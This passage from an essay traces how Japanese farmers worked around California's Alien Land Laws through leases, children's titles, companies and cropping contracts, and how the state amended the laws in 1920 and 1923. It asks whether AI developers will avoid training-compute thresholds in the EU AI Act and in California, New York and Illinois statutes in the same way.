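# California's Alien Land Laws and AI compute thresholds: will fixed cutoffs be avoided and amended in the same way?

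## The land law, the compute threshold and the question

California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred immigrants from owning farmland if federal law excluded them from citizenship because of their race. In practice, it targeted Japanese farmers. Many found lawful ways to keep farming, and the state amended the law in 1920 and 1923 to close those ways off.

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff that brings an artificial intelligence (AI) model under a rule once the amount of arithmetic used to train it passes a stated number. The European Union and three American states have enacted such cutoffs since 2024. Some people who study them expect developers to build powerful models that stay under the number, which would leave legislators closing one gap after another, as California did with its Alien Land Laws.

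The land law and the compute laws each set a fixed cutoff and apply to people or companies that may prefer to be on the other side of it. Their purposes have nothing in common. California passed the land law to deny people a livelihood because of their race, while the compute laws mostly require very large companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

### The farmers and the 1913 act

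Japanese immigration to the American mainland jumped in 1900, when more than 12,000 people arrived, many of them just released from indentured labor in Hawaii. In California they took up farm work that Chinese laborers had done until the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 sharply reduced their numbers. Many moved from wage labor to tenant farming, hoping to save enough to buy land, and they specialized in perishable crops. By 1915 they grew three quarters of the vegetables eaten in Los Angeles. When the land law passed, at most 50,000 Japanese people lived in a state of 2.5 million, and they owned only 12,726 acres out of some 27 million, or about one acre in 2,100.

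None of these immigrants could become American citizens. Congress had restricted naturalization to "free white persons" in 1790 and added people of African birth or descent in 1870 (Aoki 1998, *No Right to Own?*). Japanese immigrants fell into neither group. Lawmakers called people in this position "aliens ineligible to citizenship". The phrase also covered immigrants from China, Korea and India, but the legal scholar Aoki regards it as a euphemism that disguised a law against the Issei, the first generation of Japanese immigrants. Their U.S.-born children were citizens from birth.

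Section 1 of the State of California's *California Alien Land Law (1913)* gave aliens eligible to citizenship the same land rights as citizens. Section 2 gave all other aliens only the land rights prescribed by a treaty with their own country, "and not otherwise". The 1911 treaty between the United States and Japan covered property for homes and businesses but not farmland. Japanese immigrants therefore could not buy farms in California after the act took effect on August 10, 1913, although the words "Japanese" and "race" do not appear in it.

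Section 2 also contained an exception, which legislators had added by amendment, that let ineligible aliens lease farmland for up to three years, and the text did not limit renewals. Section 3 applied the same restrictions to companies, but only if ineligible aliens made up a majority of the members or owned a majority of the issued stock, so a company in which they held exactly half was exempt. The act therefore had two numerical cutoffs, three years and one half, that a farmer or a lawyer could find by reading it.

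The penalty was escheat, the forfeiture of property to the state. Farmland bought in breach of the act went to California once the attorney general had sued and won. For an unlawful lease, the court valued the lease, ordered a sale of the land itself, paid the state the value of the lease plus costs, and divided the rest among the parties, so the landlord could lose the farm too. Japanese farmers kept land they already owned because the forfeiture rules applied only to property "hereafter acquired". Their ineligible heirs could not keep it, so a probate court would sell the land and give them the money.

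The law was racist in aim, and Ulysses S. Webb, the state attorney general, who helped write it, said so in public. On August 9, 1913, the day before the act took effect, he told the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco that the "fundamental basis" of all legislation on the subject, state and federal, was "race undesirability". Supporters had argued in the same terms while the bill was pending. Kent (1913), a California congressman, defended the bill to the secretary of state in *William Kent to William Jennings Bryan*, writing that the country had curtailed Asian immigrants' access to citizenship "in the interest of the white race". Some Californians objected. David Starr Jordan of Stanford University saw in the land bills a wish to make political capital "by nagging the Japanese". In *David S. Jordan to Woodrow Wilson*, he wrote that no Japanese laborers had come for six years and that the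 Japanese population was not growing. The Wilson administration also discouraged the bill, but it passed the state senate by 35 votes to 2 and the assembly by 72 to 3.

The legislature used eligibility for citizenship as a proxy, an easily established fact that a rule uses in place of what its makers care about. It tracked race very closely because federal law already defined eligibility by race. Farmers could not change their own eligibility, but they found ways to keep farming by changing how they held land, for how long and in whose name.

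### Training compute and the laws that use it

The compute laws also rely on a proxy. Lawmakers care about what an AI model can do, particularly whether it could carry out a cyberattack without supervision or help someone build a biological weapon. These capabilities are hard to measure and easy to dispute, so lawmakers set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train the model instead.

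Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training the model works through text that its developers have cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. That makes two operations plus four, and so a rule of thumb:

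C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in the annex to its guidelines for AI providers as an approximation for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. For those models, P should be the number of active parameters.

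One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model took nearly twice the compute, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model crosses a threshold. At the scale of the laws' thresholds, a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 170 trillion.

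A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts this method too. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at half speed would need about three months to perform 10^26 operations.

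That sort of scale explains much of the measure's appeal to lawmakers. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining frontier model* that compute is "easy to count and hard to fake". A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spares small firms. In the findings attached to its own law, the California legislature said it wanted to reach the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

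The proxy also had good empirical support when lawmakers first adopted it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a period when the results of a few very long computations at a few large laboratories defined the frontier. Ansari thinks that period is over because developers now get a good deal of capability from computation done after training, while the model is answering. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about how far this weakens the link between training compute and capability.

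As of December 2026 four laws contain a compute threshold, two of them already in effect.

| Law | Cutoff | What the number does | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | raises a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | August 2, 2025 (fines from August 2, 2026) |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | defines a "frontier model" | January 1, 2026 |
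| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | defines a "frontier model" | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | defines a "frontier model" | January 1, 2027 (safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028) |

Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 left the European threshold at 10^25, as shown in the consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The chapter on general-purpose models still applies from August 2, 2025, according to the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. California's statute sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and counts later fine-tuning toward it. The text is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The statute took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins's *California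 SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the state's 2025 version of the law before it took effect, replaced it with definitions that follow California's almost word for word, and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copied the same definition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

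The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds greatly affects how many models each covers. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Rijo notes that far fewer are above 10^26.

The thresholds also differ in legal effect. In Europe the legal test is capability, and exceeding 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model meets it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition itself, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, whatever it can do. A developer trying to avoid the rule by staying under the threshold would therefore have more certainty in California than in Europe.

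The drafters of the 1913 land law and of SB 53 in 2025 both expected to revisit their work. Under Section 7, the land law did not limit the state's power to pass further laws on alien landholding. In 2025 the California legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 also requires a yearly review of its definitions.

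### The question and its terms

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then cuts it to 9 × 10^25 so that the model won't count as a frontier model under SB 53. This is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the words of a rule do not apply. If the developer goes ahead with the larger run and reports the smaller figure, that is evasion, which in modern usage means breaking a rule and hiding it. Writers on the land laws often used "evasion" for both, and much of what they called evasion was lawful when farmers did it.

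Suppose training methods improve, so that training an equally capable model takes 9 × 10^25 operations instead of the 1.2 × 10^26 it took a year earlier. Developers adopt the new methods to save money, and models as capable as those the statute used to cover now fall below its threshold. This is drift, in which a rule loses coverage because technology changes, without anyone acting to escape it.

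Avoidance, evasion and drift look alike from the outside. Each leaves a powerful model with a reported figure of 9 × 10^25, and only evidence about the developer's reasons or the true size of the run can distinguish them. But they need different remedies. A patch, an amendment that closes one identified gap in a rule, suits avoidance because the legislature can name and forbid a particular arrangement. A state needs inspectors and penalties more than new wording to stop evasion. With drift, there is no arrangement to forbid, so a legislature that wants to restore the rule's coverage has to change the threshold or measure something else.

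The question is whether developers will avoid compute thresholds as Japanese farmers avoided the 1913 act, and whether legislators will respond with a series of fixes like those of 1920 and 1923. Avoidance and amendment can also happen separately. Developers might avoid a threshold for years while no legislature acts, and drift alone might force repeated amendments.

Some expect developers to find ways around any fixed number. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarizes, identify four techniques for doing so, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and using more computation when the model answers. Defenders of thresholds, such as Erben and colleagues, want regulators to keep the number as a first filter and revise it as the technology changes. Others would replace it, either with a measure that accounts for several sources of capability, as Watson proposes, or with rules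 that apply to the company rather than to individual models.

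## How the 1920 and 1923 laws closed evasions of the 1913 law

Japanese farmers had four main ways to keep farming under the 1913 act. They could sign successive three-year leases, buy land in the name of a child who was an American citizen, buy it through a company, or farm someone else's land for a share of the crop. California acted against the first three in 1920 and against crop shares in 1923. The courts let most of these changes stand but struck down one part.

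### The 1920 initiative

In the spring of 1919, the legislature was considering new land bills. Robert Lansing, the U.S. secretary of state, cabled from the Versailles peace conference, where Japan was a participant, that such a law would be unfortunate, and the legislators postponed the bills. Governor William D. Stephens then asked the California State Board of Control to study Asian immigration and landholding. Its report, *California and the Oriental* (1920), opens with a long letter from Stephens to Lansing's successor.

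Stephens complained in the letter that "legal subterfuges" had almost defeated the purpose of the 1913 act. He listed companies, stock and land held by trustees, and deeds to infant children. He wanted a stricter law for racial reasons, basing California's case on "the principle of race self-preservation". He was a biased source, but court records from the next few years confirm his account of how these methods worked.

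Campaigners were already collecting signatures for an initiative, a law that voters pass directly. Voters approved it on November 2, 1920, by 668,483 to 222,086, or 75.1 percent, according to the UC Law San Francisco record of the State of California's *Alien Land Law* (1920). It took effect on December 9.

The initiative replaced the 1913 act, under which only the attorney general could sue to take land and nobody risked prison. It let county district attorneys sue as well, and two people who conspired to transfer farmland in breach of the new act faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Several landowners and farmers told the courts that they were afraid to sign a contract even to test the law, so they asked for a ruling first. Much of what is known about the contracts comes from those lawsuits.

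Section 9 was an anti-avoidance clause, a provision that catches arrangements by their substance or purpose, whatever their form. It voided any transfer of land, "though colorable in form", that the parties made "with intent to prevent, evade or avoid escheat". "Colorable" here means valid on its face. Intent is hard to prove, so the drafters listed three situations in which a court would presume it unless the owner showed otherwise:

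- An ineligible alien paid for land that went into someone else's name.
- Land went to a company in which ineligible aliens held a majority of the shares, counting shares that they had paid for but other people held.
- An ineligible alien took a mortgage on land and got possession or control of it.

Stephens had complained about trustees, children and companies but not mortgages, so the drafters were also trying to anticipate new evasions. They also let courts infer intent from other facts. But section 9 covered only transfers of land "or of an interest therein", and that phrase later proved a serious limit.

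Section 13 allowed the legislature to amend the initiative, but only "in furtherance of its purpose and to facilitate its operation". Legislators could tighten the law under this clause but not relax it.

### Renewed three-year leases

Leasing was the least devious of the four methods, and Stephens did not count it among the subterfuges. The State of California's 1913 act allowed farm leases of up to three years, to companies as well as individuals, and did not limit renewals. A farmer with a willing landlord could therefore legally farm the same land indefinitely by renewing the lease.

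Many landlords had a financial reason to lease to Japanese farmers. When the California State Board of Control asked county farm advisers how Asian farmers secured leases, the most common answer, given by eight advisers, was that Japanese tenants paid more rent.

Section 2 of the 1920 initiative closed the leasing route by repeating the 1913 wording without the clause that allowed leases. The 1911 treaty gave Japanese citizens no right to lease farmland, so from December 1920 they could not sign a new farm lease of any length. Existing leases continued because the forfeiture rules applied only to interests "hereafter acquired".

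Porterfield, a landowner in Los Angeles County, and Mizuno, a Japanese farmer, asked a federal court to stop Attorney General Ulysses S. Webb, who had helped write the 1913 act, from enforcing the 1920 act against a lease between them. Three judges in San Francisco refused on December 19, 1921, according to *Alien Land Law Valid* (1921), an Associated Press report in the Seattle Times. The U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the lease ban in *Porterfield v. Webb* (1923) on November 12, 1923.

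The leasing rule did not need to be amended again. A shorter maximum term would have given farmers and their lawyers a new limit to work around, but a complete ban had no such limit. They could still write a contract that served the purpose of a lease without being one, and Porterfield and Mizuno themselves later did so.

### Land in a child's name

The 1913 act restricted aliens, but a child born in California to Japanese parents was a citizen. So a father could pay for a farm and have the seller deed it to his son or daughter.

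A small child cannot run a farm or sign contracts, so the father usually asked a court to appoint him guardian, the person legally responsible for managing a minor's property. According to the California State Board of Control, courts had appointed many parents, but by 1920 some judges were refusing because they saw the petitions as evasions of the land law. Many children then continued to own the land without a guardian.

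One refusal led to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Estate of Tetsubumi Yano* (1922). About a year before the initiative, Hayao Yano bought fourteen acres of improved land in Butte County, worth about $3,000, and had the sellers deed it directly to his daughter Tetsubumi. On October 23, 1920, ten days before the vote, when she was two years old, he petitioned the court in neighboring Sutter County to make him her guardian.

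Nobody disputed that Yano was a good father, sober and hardworking. He testified that he had put the land in his daughter Tetsubumi's name because she was a citizen and he, being Japanese, could not take title himself. The Sutter County judge turned him down on November 6. In the judge's view, Tetsubumi owned nothing because her father had used her name "solely to evade the laws of the state of California".

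The state supreme court reversed that decision by six votes to one. The majority reasoned that Tetsubumi was a citizen and that her age did not prevent her from owning land. The farm was really hers, and her father's payment gave him no hidden claim to it, since no court would enforce a trust in favor of a man whom the law barred from holding the property. Yano admitted that he had arranged the purchase this way because he could not buy for himself, but the court found his conduct "in no sense unlawful", which makes it avoidance rather than the evasion the state alleged.

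The judges could have stopped there, because the initiative was not yet in force when the Sutter County judge ruled. But section 4 of the initiative barred ineligible aliens from serving as guardians of land they could not acquire themselves, and the lower court might have used it to refuse Yano a second time. So the majority went on to decide whether section 4 was valid.

Yano's lawyers argued that the guardianship ban broke the treaty with Japan. The court disagreed because the treaty protected a Japanese resident's person and property, and a guardianship was neither. But it accepted their argument under the Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which requires a state to give every person the equal protection of its laws. California gave the parents of a child under fourteen first claim to be guardian unless they were incompetent. The majority found it arbitrary to deny that claim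 to parents who could not become citizens, because a father's eligibility for citizenship had no bearing on how well he could look after his daughter's property. The ban also burdened Tetsubumi, who would have had to accept a stranger as guardian of her farm when the children of other immigrants could have a parent.

California replied that it could single out ineligible aliens because only they used guardianship to get around the land law. The majority thought these aliens gained nothing from guardianship. A guardian had to account to the court every year, spend or save the farm's income for the child alone, accept whatever fee the court thought reasonable, and give up control when the child came of age. If Tetsubumi died, her father could not inherit the land.

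Justice Lawlor, the lone dissenter, cared more about who ran the farm. He conceded that the father took no title, but wrote that "as a practical matter he does secure control of it". He relied on a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a Pennsylvania law that barred unnaturalized immigrants from owning shotguns and rifles in order to stop them from hunting. Lawlor reasoned that California could likewise deny the father guardianship in order to protect its land law.

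The majority interpreted guardianship law better, though Lawlor's dissent probably described daily life on the fourteen acres more accurately. Within two years, other judges were asking his question, who controls and benefits from the farm, in cases about company shares and cropping contracts.

Section 9 remained in force after *Yano*. Tetsubumi's deed predated it, so the court did not need to apply it. If a father paid for land in a child's name after December 9, 1920, his payment raised the presumption that he intended to evade the law, and the state could sue for the land. Under section 5, anyone who managed such land for a child had to file an itemized account every January with the secretary of state and the county clerk. Failure to file was a crime punishable by up to a year in the county jail.

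After the court struck down the ban on guardians in *Yano*, the legislature added a new one to the Code of Civil Procedure, the state's general law on court proceedings. Section 1751a, in force from August 16, 1923, provided that "no person ineligible to citizenship" could become guardian of an estate that included any real property. This was wider than the old ban, which covered only land the guardian could not have acquired. Like the old ban, it drew the line at eligibility for citizenship, and it is hard to see how it could have survived the reasoning in *Yano*.

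The first father to face the new section 1751a avoided it because he had been appointed guardian before it took effect. A Los Angeles judge appointed T. Sakurai guardian of his daughter Mary's land on August 8, 1923, eight days before the section's effective date. Sakurai brought in the required $1,000 bond on August 18, but the judge refused to approve it because Sakurai was ineligible for citizenship. In *Sakurai v. Superior Court* (1924), the California Court of Appeal held that the appointment was complete on August 8 and ordered the judge to approve the bond. The court did not need to decide whether section 1751a was constitutional.

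Families were still using the method in the 1930s. In 1934 Kajiro Oyama paid $4,000 for six acres in southern California, had the seller deed them to his six-year-old son Fred, and about six months later petitioned a San Diego County court to make him Fred's guardian. The state later tried to take the land, and the dispute over its presumption of intent reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Oyama v. California*. The closure of this method was the least secure of the four, because the land belonged to a citizen whom the state could not make ineligible to own it.

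### Shares in farming companies

The 1913 act restricted only companies in which aliens ineligible for citizenship held a majority. According to the California State Board of Control, lawyers got around this by forming a corporation and issuing 51 percent of the stock to an American citizen, usually the company's attorney or someone in the attorney's office. The citizen held the shares as trustee for the real owner, who might be a Japanese farmer or a farmer's American-born child. The trustee put in no money, took no profit and had no say in running the farm.

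Holding land through a company had advantages over putting it in a child's name. No court supervised a company as it would a guardian, and the farmer could sell the land without waiting for the child to grow up. The board blamed the legal profession and expressed "deep regret" that some attorneys sold their talent for this purpose.

Whether these companies were lawful is less clear than in Yano's case, because the 1913 act did not define "owned". If the person named on the certificate owned the stock, the companies complied with the act, and this was avoidance in the modern sense. But if the owner was whoever had paid for the stock and took the profits, many of the companies broke the act and used a lawyer's name to hide it, which would now be called evasion.

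The 1920 initiative kept the majority test for deciding whether a company itself could hold land, but it barred ineligible aliens from acquiring even one share in a company "authorized to acquire, possess, enjoy or convey agricultural land". Any share bought in breach of the rule went to the state. Section 9 dealt with trustees by counting shares according to who had paid for them. Arizona had set a lower cutoff in 1917, when it barred companies from acquiring land if more than 30 percent of their stock belonged to people who were neither citizens nor eligible or intending to become citizens. A lower cutoff alone would not have stopped evasion through trustees in California, because a lawyer who could find a trustee for 51 percent of the stock could find one for 70 percent.

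The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the share ban in *Frick v. Webb* (1923). Frick, an American citizen, owned 28 shares in the Merced Farm Company, which had 2,200 acres of California farmland. He wanted to sell them to Satow, a Japanese citizen living in the state. Attorney General Webb threatened to take the shares if the sale went ahead, and the two men sued to stop him.

Their lawyer argued that a share of stock is personal property, and that a state's old power to keep aliens from owning land did not extend to it. He also argued that the treaty with Japan, which guaranteed the right "to carry on trade", covered buying and selling securities. Webb answered that the power to control land would be worth little if people could defeat it through "the mechanical device of a corporation".

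The Court ruled for Webb on November 19, 1923. It held that a state that could keep ineligible aliens from owning farmland directly could also forbid "indirect as well as direct ownership and control". The opinion does not give the fraction of the company that the 28 shares represented, which made no difference under the 1920 wording. Satow may have been buying a small part of a large farm that he would never have controlled.

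The new rule closed the gap, but it was much broader than the problem that prompted it and covered investments no one had complained about. Frick and Satow had pointed out in the lower court that almost every California corporation was authorized to hold farmland, whether or not it did, so read literally the clause barred Japanese residents from buying stock in most of the state's companies. Webb replied that the judges did not need to consider this because the Merced company did own farmland, and the Supreme Court did not address the point.

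### Cropping contracts

Under a cropping contract, a person farms someone else's land in return for a share of the crop or its proceeds. California courts had ruled on such contracts since at least 1861, when the state supreme court held that a man who farmed on shares was not a tenant. The owner kept legal possession of the land, and the cropper had at most a share in the harvest.

That old rule mattered because the 1913 and 1920 laws both restricted the right to acquire, possess, enjoy or transfer "real property, or any interest therein". If a cropper had no interest in the land, neither law seemed to cover him. The anti-avoidance clause would not have helped the state either, because it also applied only to transfers of land or an interest in it. The initiative's drafters knew about cropping contracts. In section 5 they required trustees to include the contracts in their yearly accounts,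 but they did not forbid them.

In June 1920, five months before the vote, Stephens wrote to the secretary of state that the initiative would not "forestall the ingenuity of legal counsel", who would keep Japanese farmers in control of their land through employment contracts. His advisers had told him that the federal constitution and the treaty prevented California from outlawing such contracts. He supported the initiative anyway, saying that it would go as far as the state's power allowed. Lawyers did use such contracts, as he had predicted, but it turned out that the state had the power to go further.

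J. J. O'Brien, who had a ten-acre farm in Santa Clara County, wanted to sign a contract with a Japanese farmer named Inouye. The contract was at issue in *O'Brien v. Webb* (1921), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the agreement, O'Brien wished to "employ cropper" for four years "as an employé". Inouye would plant, tend and harvest berries and vegetables and keep half the crop. He would have housing on the land and could hire workers who would live there too, and O'Brien promised not to interfere with him.

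The three federal judges who refused to protect Porterfield's lease allowed this contract. They thought the law was meant to keep ownership and legal interests in farmland from people who could never become citizens, and they saw no sign that it was meant to stop a man from working for a share of a crop. They ordered Webb and the local district attorney not to enforce the act against the pair. Farmers and landowners who had just lost the right to sign leases could now use a contract that a federal court had approved.

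Others copied O'Brien's contract. On March 20, 1922, a farmer named K. Okahara signed a five-year agreement for twenty acres in Placer County with Tom Vicencio, himself a tenant there. The county charged Okahara with conspiring to transfer an interest in land, and he petitioned for habeas corpus, a court order releasing someone held unlawfully. The California Supreme Court quoted the contract at length in *In Re Okahara* (1923) and had "no doubt" that its drafters had patterned it on O'Brien's.

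The drafters had removed the features of a lease. They called Vicencio the "employer" and Okahara the "contractor". They gave Okahara "access" to the land at convenient times instead of a tenant's possession. All the crops belonged to Vicencio, who would sell them and pay Okahara half the net proceeds in cash within thirty days. Vicencio could end the arrangement on ten days' notice by paying the usual local wages for work already done.

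In other respects Okahara looked much like a tenant. He was to clear the land at $50 an acre, plant an orchard, and grow berries and vegetables between the rows. He supplied the labor and most of the equipment, and Vicencio had no control over him or his workers. Most of his income would depend on the harvest.

The court released him on June 28, 1923. The judges were willing to assume someone had "artfully and adroitly" drafted the contract to avoid the statute, but they asked only whether it broke the law as written. "Acquire", "possess", "enjoy" and "transfer" were old terms of property law, and none of them covered a man who was paid from the sale of crops. If the state believed the contract was a sham, it could try to prove that the parties had a different arrangement in practice.

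The state had already changed the words. Eight days earlier, on June 20, an amendment to the land law had won approval, too late to affect a contract from 1922. Since *Okahara* was still undecided when the legislature acted, the lawmakers were probably responding to the federal ruling for O'Brien. The amendment made three changes that mattered to croppers, which the California Supreme Court's *In Re Nose* (1924) sets out:

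- Section 2 now restricted the right to "use, cultivate, occupy" farmland as well as to acquire or possess it, and it covered having the "beneficial use" of land "in whole or in part".
- Section 8 now included cropping contracts, "hereby declared to constitute an interest in real property less than the fee", the fee being full ownership.
- Section 10, the conspiracy clause, now applied to breaches of any part of the act.

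The change to section 8 addressed only one arrangement. The new verbs in section 2 covered more, because they described what a farmer does on the land, regardless of what he owns. A lawyer could rename a cropping contract, but would find it difficult to write a farming agreement that did not involve cultivating the land.

The cases show that the 1923 law first declared cropping contracts an interest in land. The 1920 law mentioned them only in its list of things that trustees had to report. Aoki instead dates the ban on these contracts to the 1920 law, which he describes as classifying them as interests in land.

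The U.S. Supreme Court then reached the same result without the new words. In *Webb v. O'Brien* (1923), decided on the same day as *Frick*, it relied on the 1920 text to reverse the 1921 ruling. Section 2 gave ineligible aliens the land rights in the treaty "and not otherwise". The treaty gave them no right to use or benefit from farmland, so in the Court's view the act denied them any such right, whether or not the contract transferred an interest in the land. The Court expressly left open whether the contract did transfer one.

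The justices accepted that O'Brien's agreement had elements of employment, but thought it "more than a contract of employment". Inouye would have the farm for four years, live on it, house his workers there and get his whole return from the crop, which gave him much the same control and benefit as a tenant. The justices also worried that such contracts might fill California's farmland with people who could not become citizens. In the Seattle Times' *Alien Land Ban Tightened!* (1923), Seattle prosecutor Malcolm Douglas welcomed the decision as removing a major obstacle to his own cases. Washington State's law, however, already defined ownership to include a right to benefit from land, as the Washington Supreme Court (1924) noted.

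The phrase "and not otherwise" had been in the law since 1913. On the Supreme Court's reading, the 1920 act had always prohibited O'Brien's contract, and in 1923 the legislature closed a gap that federal judges had created by reading the act narrowly. But lawmakers could not have known in June that the Court would read the act this way. Without the amendment, prosecutors would also still have had to contend with *Okahara* whenever they brought a criminal charge.

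Porterfield and Mizuno tried again in the state courts with a more cautious contract. It ran for one year, provided no housing, and gave Mizuno only the right to come and go as the work required, in return for 60 percent of the crop. They relied on *Okahara*, but in *Porterfield v. Webb* (1924) the California Supreme Court confined that decision to the criminal clause, adopted the U.S. Supreme Court's reading of the act, and ruled against them. The court noted the "many insistent efforts" of owners and croppers to write a contract that would work, and predicted that they would keep failing.

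Nose's contract was even more like an ordinary job. It covered about eight acres in Los Angeles County, fixed his days and hours, and paid him $100 a month. It also gave him half the net profits of the crop, "as an additional wage", to encourage him to be industrious. He was in custody on a conspiracy charge and, like Okahara, sought release through habeas corpus. On December 9, 1924, the California Supreme Court returned him to custody because the contract would have given him the use and benefit of the land.

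Nose had also argued that the 1923 amendments were invalid because section 13 let the legislature further the initiative's purpose but not extend its prohibitions. The judges held that the new words merely served the act's original purpose. They declined to decide whether a legislature can turn a cropping contract into an interest in land by declaring it one, since it was enough that the legislature could forbid such contracts.

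Okahara and Nose were each due half the profit from their crops, but the court freed Okahara and, eighteen months later, did not free Nose. It had judged Okahara under the 1920 text. By the time it ruled on Nose, the 1923 amendments were in force and the U.S. Supreme Court had told judges to look at a contract's practical result. Farmers had meanwhile been giving up more with each attempt to get around the law. Inouye's contract gave him four years, a house and half the crop, while Nose's set fixed hours and monthly pay. Ordinary wage labor remained lawful, and the judges cited this as proof that the law did not deny anyone a living.

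| Method | What allowed it | What the state did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed leases | The 1913 act permitted three-year farm leases and set no limit on renewals | Voters removed the exception in 1920 | The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Porterfield v. Webb* (1923) |
| Land in a child's name | The act restricted aliens, and the children were citizens | Voters barred ineligible guardians and added a presumption of intent in 1920; the legislature passed a new guardian ban in 1923 | *Yano* (1922) struck down the 1920 guardian ban; *Sakurai* (1924) protected a father appointed before the 1923 ban |
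| Farming companies | The act restricted only companies with an ineligible majority | Voters banned new share purchases in 1920 and counted shares by who paid for them | *Frick* (1923) upheld the ban on buying shares |
| Cropping contracts | The 1913 and 1920 laws covered land and interests in land, and a cropper traditionally had neither | The legislature named cropping contracts in 1923 and added "use, cultivate, occupy" | A federal court allowed them in 1921 and *Okahara* (June 1923) freed a farmer; *Webb v. O'Brien* (November 1923) reversed the federal ruling, and *Nose* (1924) upheld the amendments |

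## What the land law amendments achieved and how they ended

Japanese farmers held far more California land in 1919 than before the 1913 act. By 1925, they held about a third less. Economic historians disagree about how much of that fall the 1920 initiative caused. California kept amending the law until 1945. It stopped because voters and courts turned against the law, even though families could still hold farms in their children's names.

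### Acreage before and after the amendments

When Governor Stephens argued for a stricter law in 1920, he relied on a count by the California State Board of Control. It found that Japanese farmers and Japanese-controlled companies occupied 458,056 acres at the end of 1919, up from 83,252 in 1909. Jean Pajus, who published a book about Japanese Californians in 1937, divided the 1919 total into owned and leased land, and *Urban Japanese Counties with Cities of 25,000 and up in 1930* reproduces the figures. The owned acreage for 1909 comes from a state investigation that year. The total for 1925 comes from the Japanese American National Museum's *Alien Land Laws* (1992), part of an exhibition catalogue.

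| Year | Acres owned | Acres leased or farmed on shares | Total acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 10,791 | 72,461 | 83,252 |
| End of 1919 | 74,769 | 383,287 | 458,056 |
| 1925 | – | – | 307,966 |

Owned land grew about sevenfold in this decade, even though the law barred Japanese immigrants from buying farms for more than six of those years. According to Minohara's *The Road to Exclusion* (1996), owned land more than doubled between 1914 and 1920. Companies probably account for much of the increase. The 1919 total includes about 31,000 acres that Japanese-controlled companies were still buying under contract. If Pajus counted that land as owned, as the board did in its totals for all Asian farmers, it made up two fifths of the owned acreage.

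Stephens complained that farmers had evaded the 1913 act and cited the growth in total acreage, but his starting figure dates from four years before the act. *Forgotten Legacy*, an account of Japanese immigrants in California, gives 99,524 acres for 1910 and 281,687 for 1913. If the 1913 figure is right, more than half of the decade's growth came before the act could have had much effect.

That assumption is doubtful, because the same account's total for 1920 leaves out owned land and an official count soon after the act was far lower. In November 1914, the statistician of the state board of agriculture reported only 12,726 acres owned and 17,696 leased, according to the newspaper story *Japanese Holdings in California Land*. The owned figure is identical to a 1912 count, so the statistician probably reused an old number, and the leased figure may omit land farmed on shares. The higher estimate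 is still nine times the lower one, so it is impossible to say precisely how much land farmers gained under the 1913 act.

The First World War also raised demand for food. The market value of crops from Japanese farms rose from $6.2 million in 1909 to $67.1 million in 1919, far faster than their acreage. A cautious reading is that the 1913 act did not stop Japanese farmers from expanding during a boom. At the peak they held only about 1.5 percent of the state's farmland by Pajus's figures, though their holdings were equal to about 12 percent of its irrigated land.

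Between 1919 and 1925 the total fell by 150,090 acres. This drop alone doesn't prove that the law's backers got what they wanted, although the museum's catalogue treats it as proof. Farming slumped in the 1920s, and some farmers would have given up land under any law. The 1920 initiative also gave farmers and landlords a reason to avoid written agreements, so a count in 1925 could have missed land that Japanese families were still working.

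### The dispute over the 1920 law

According to the economist Suzuki (2004), in *Important or Impotent*, historians broadly agree that the 1913 act had little effect but differ over the 1920 initiative. The economic historian Higgs (1978), in *Landless by Law*, gathered evidence that California seldom enforced the initiative. For example, the legal historian Frank Chuman counted 16 reported escheat cases between 1920 and 1940, fewer than one a year. Higgs adds that there were undoubtedly others, because cases that ended in a trial court without an appeal would not appear in the published reports.

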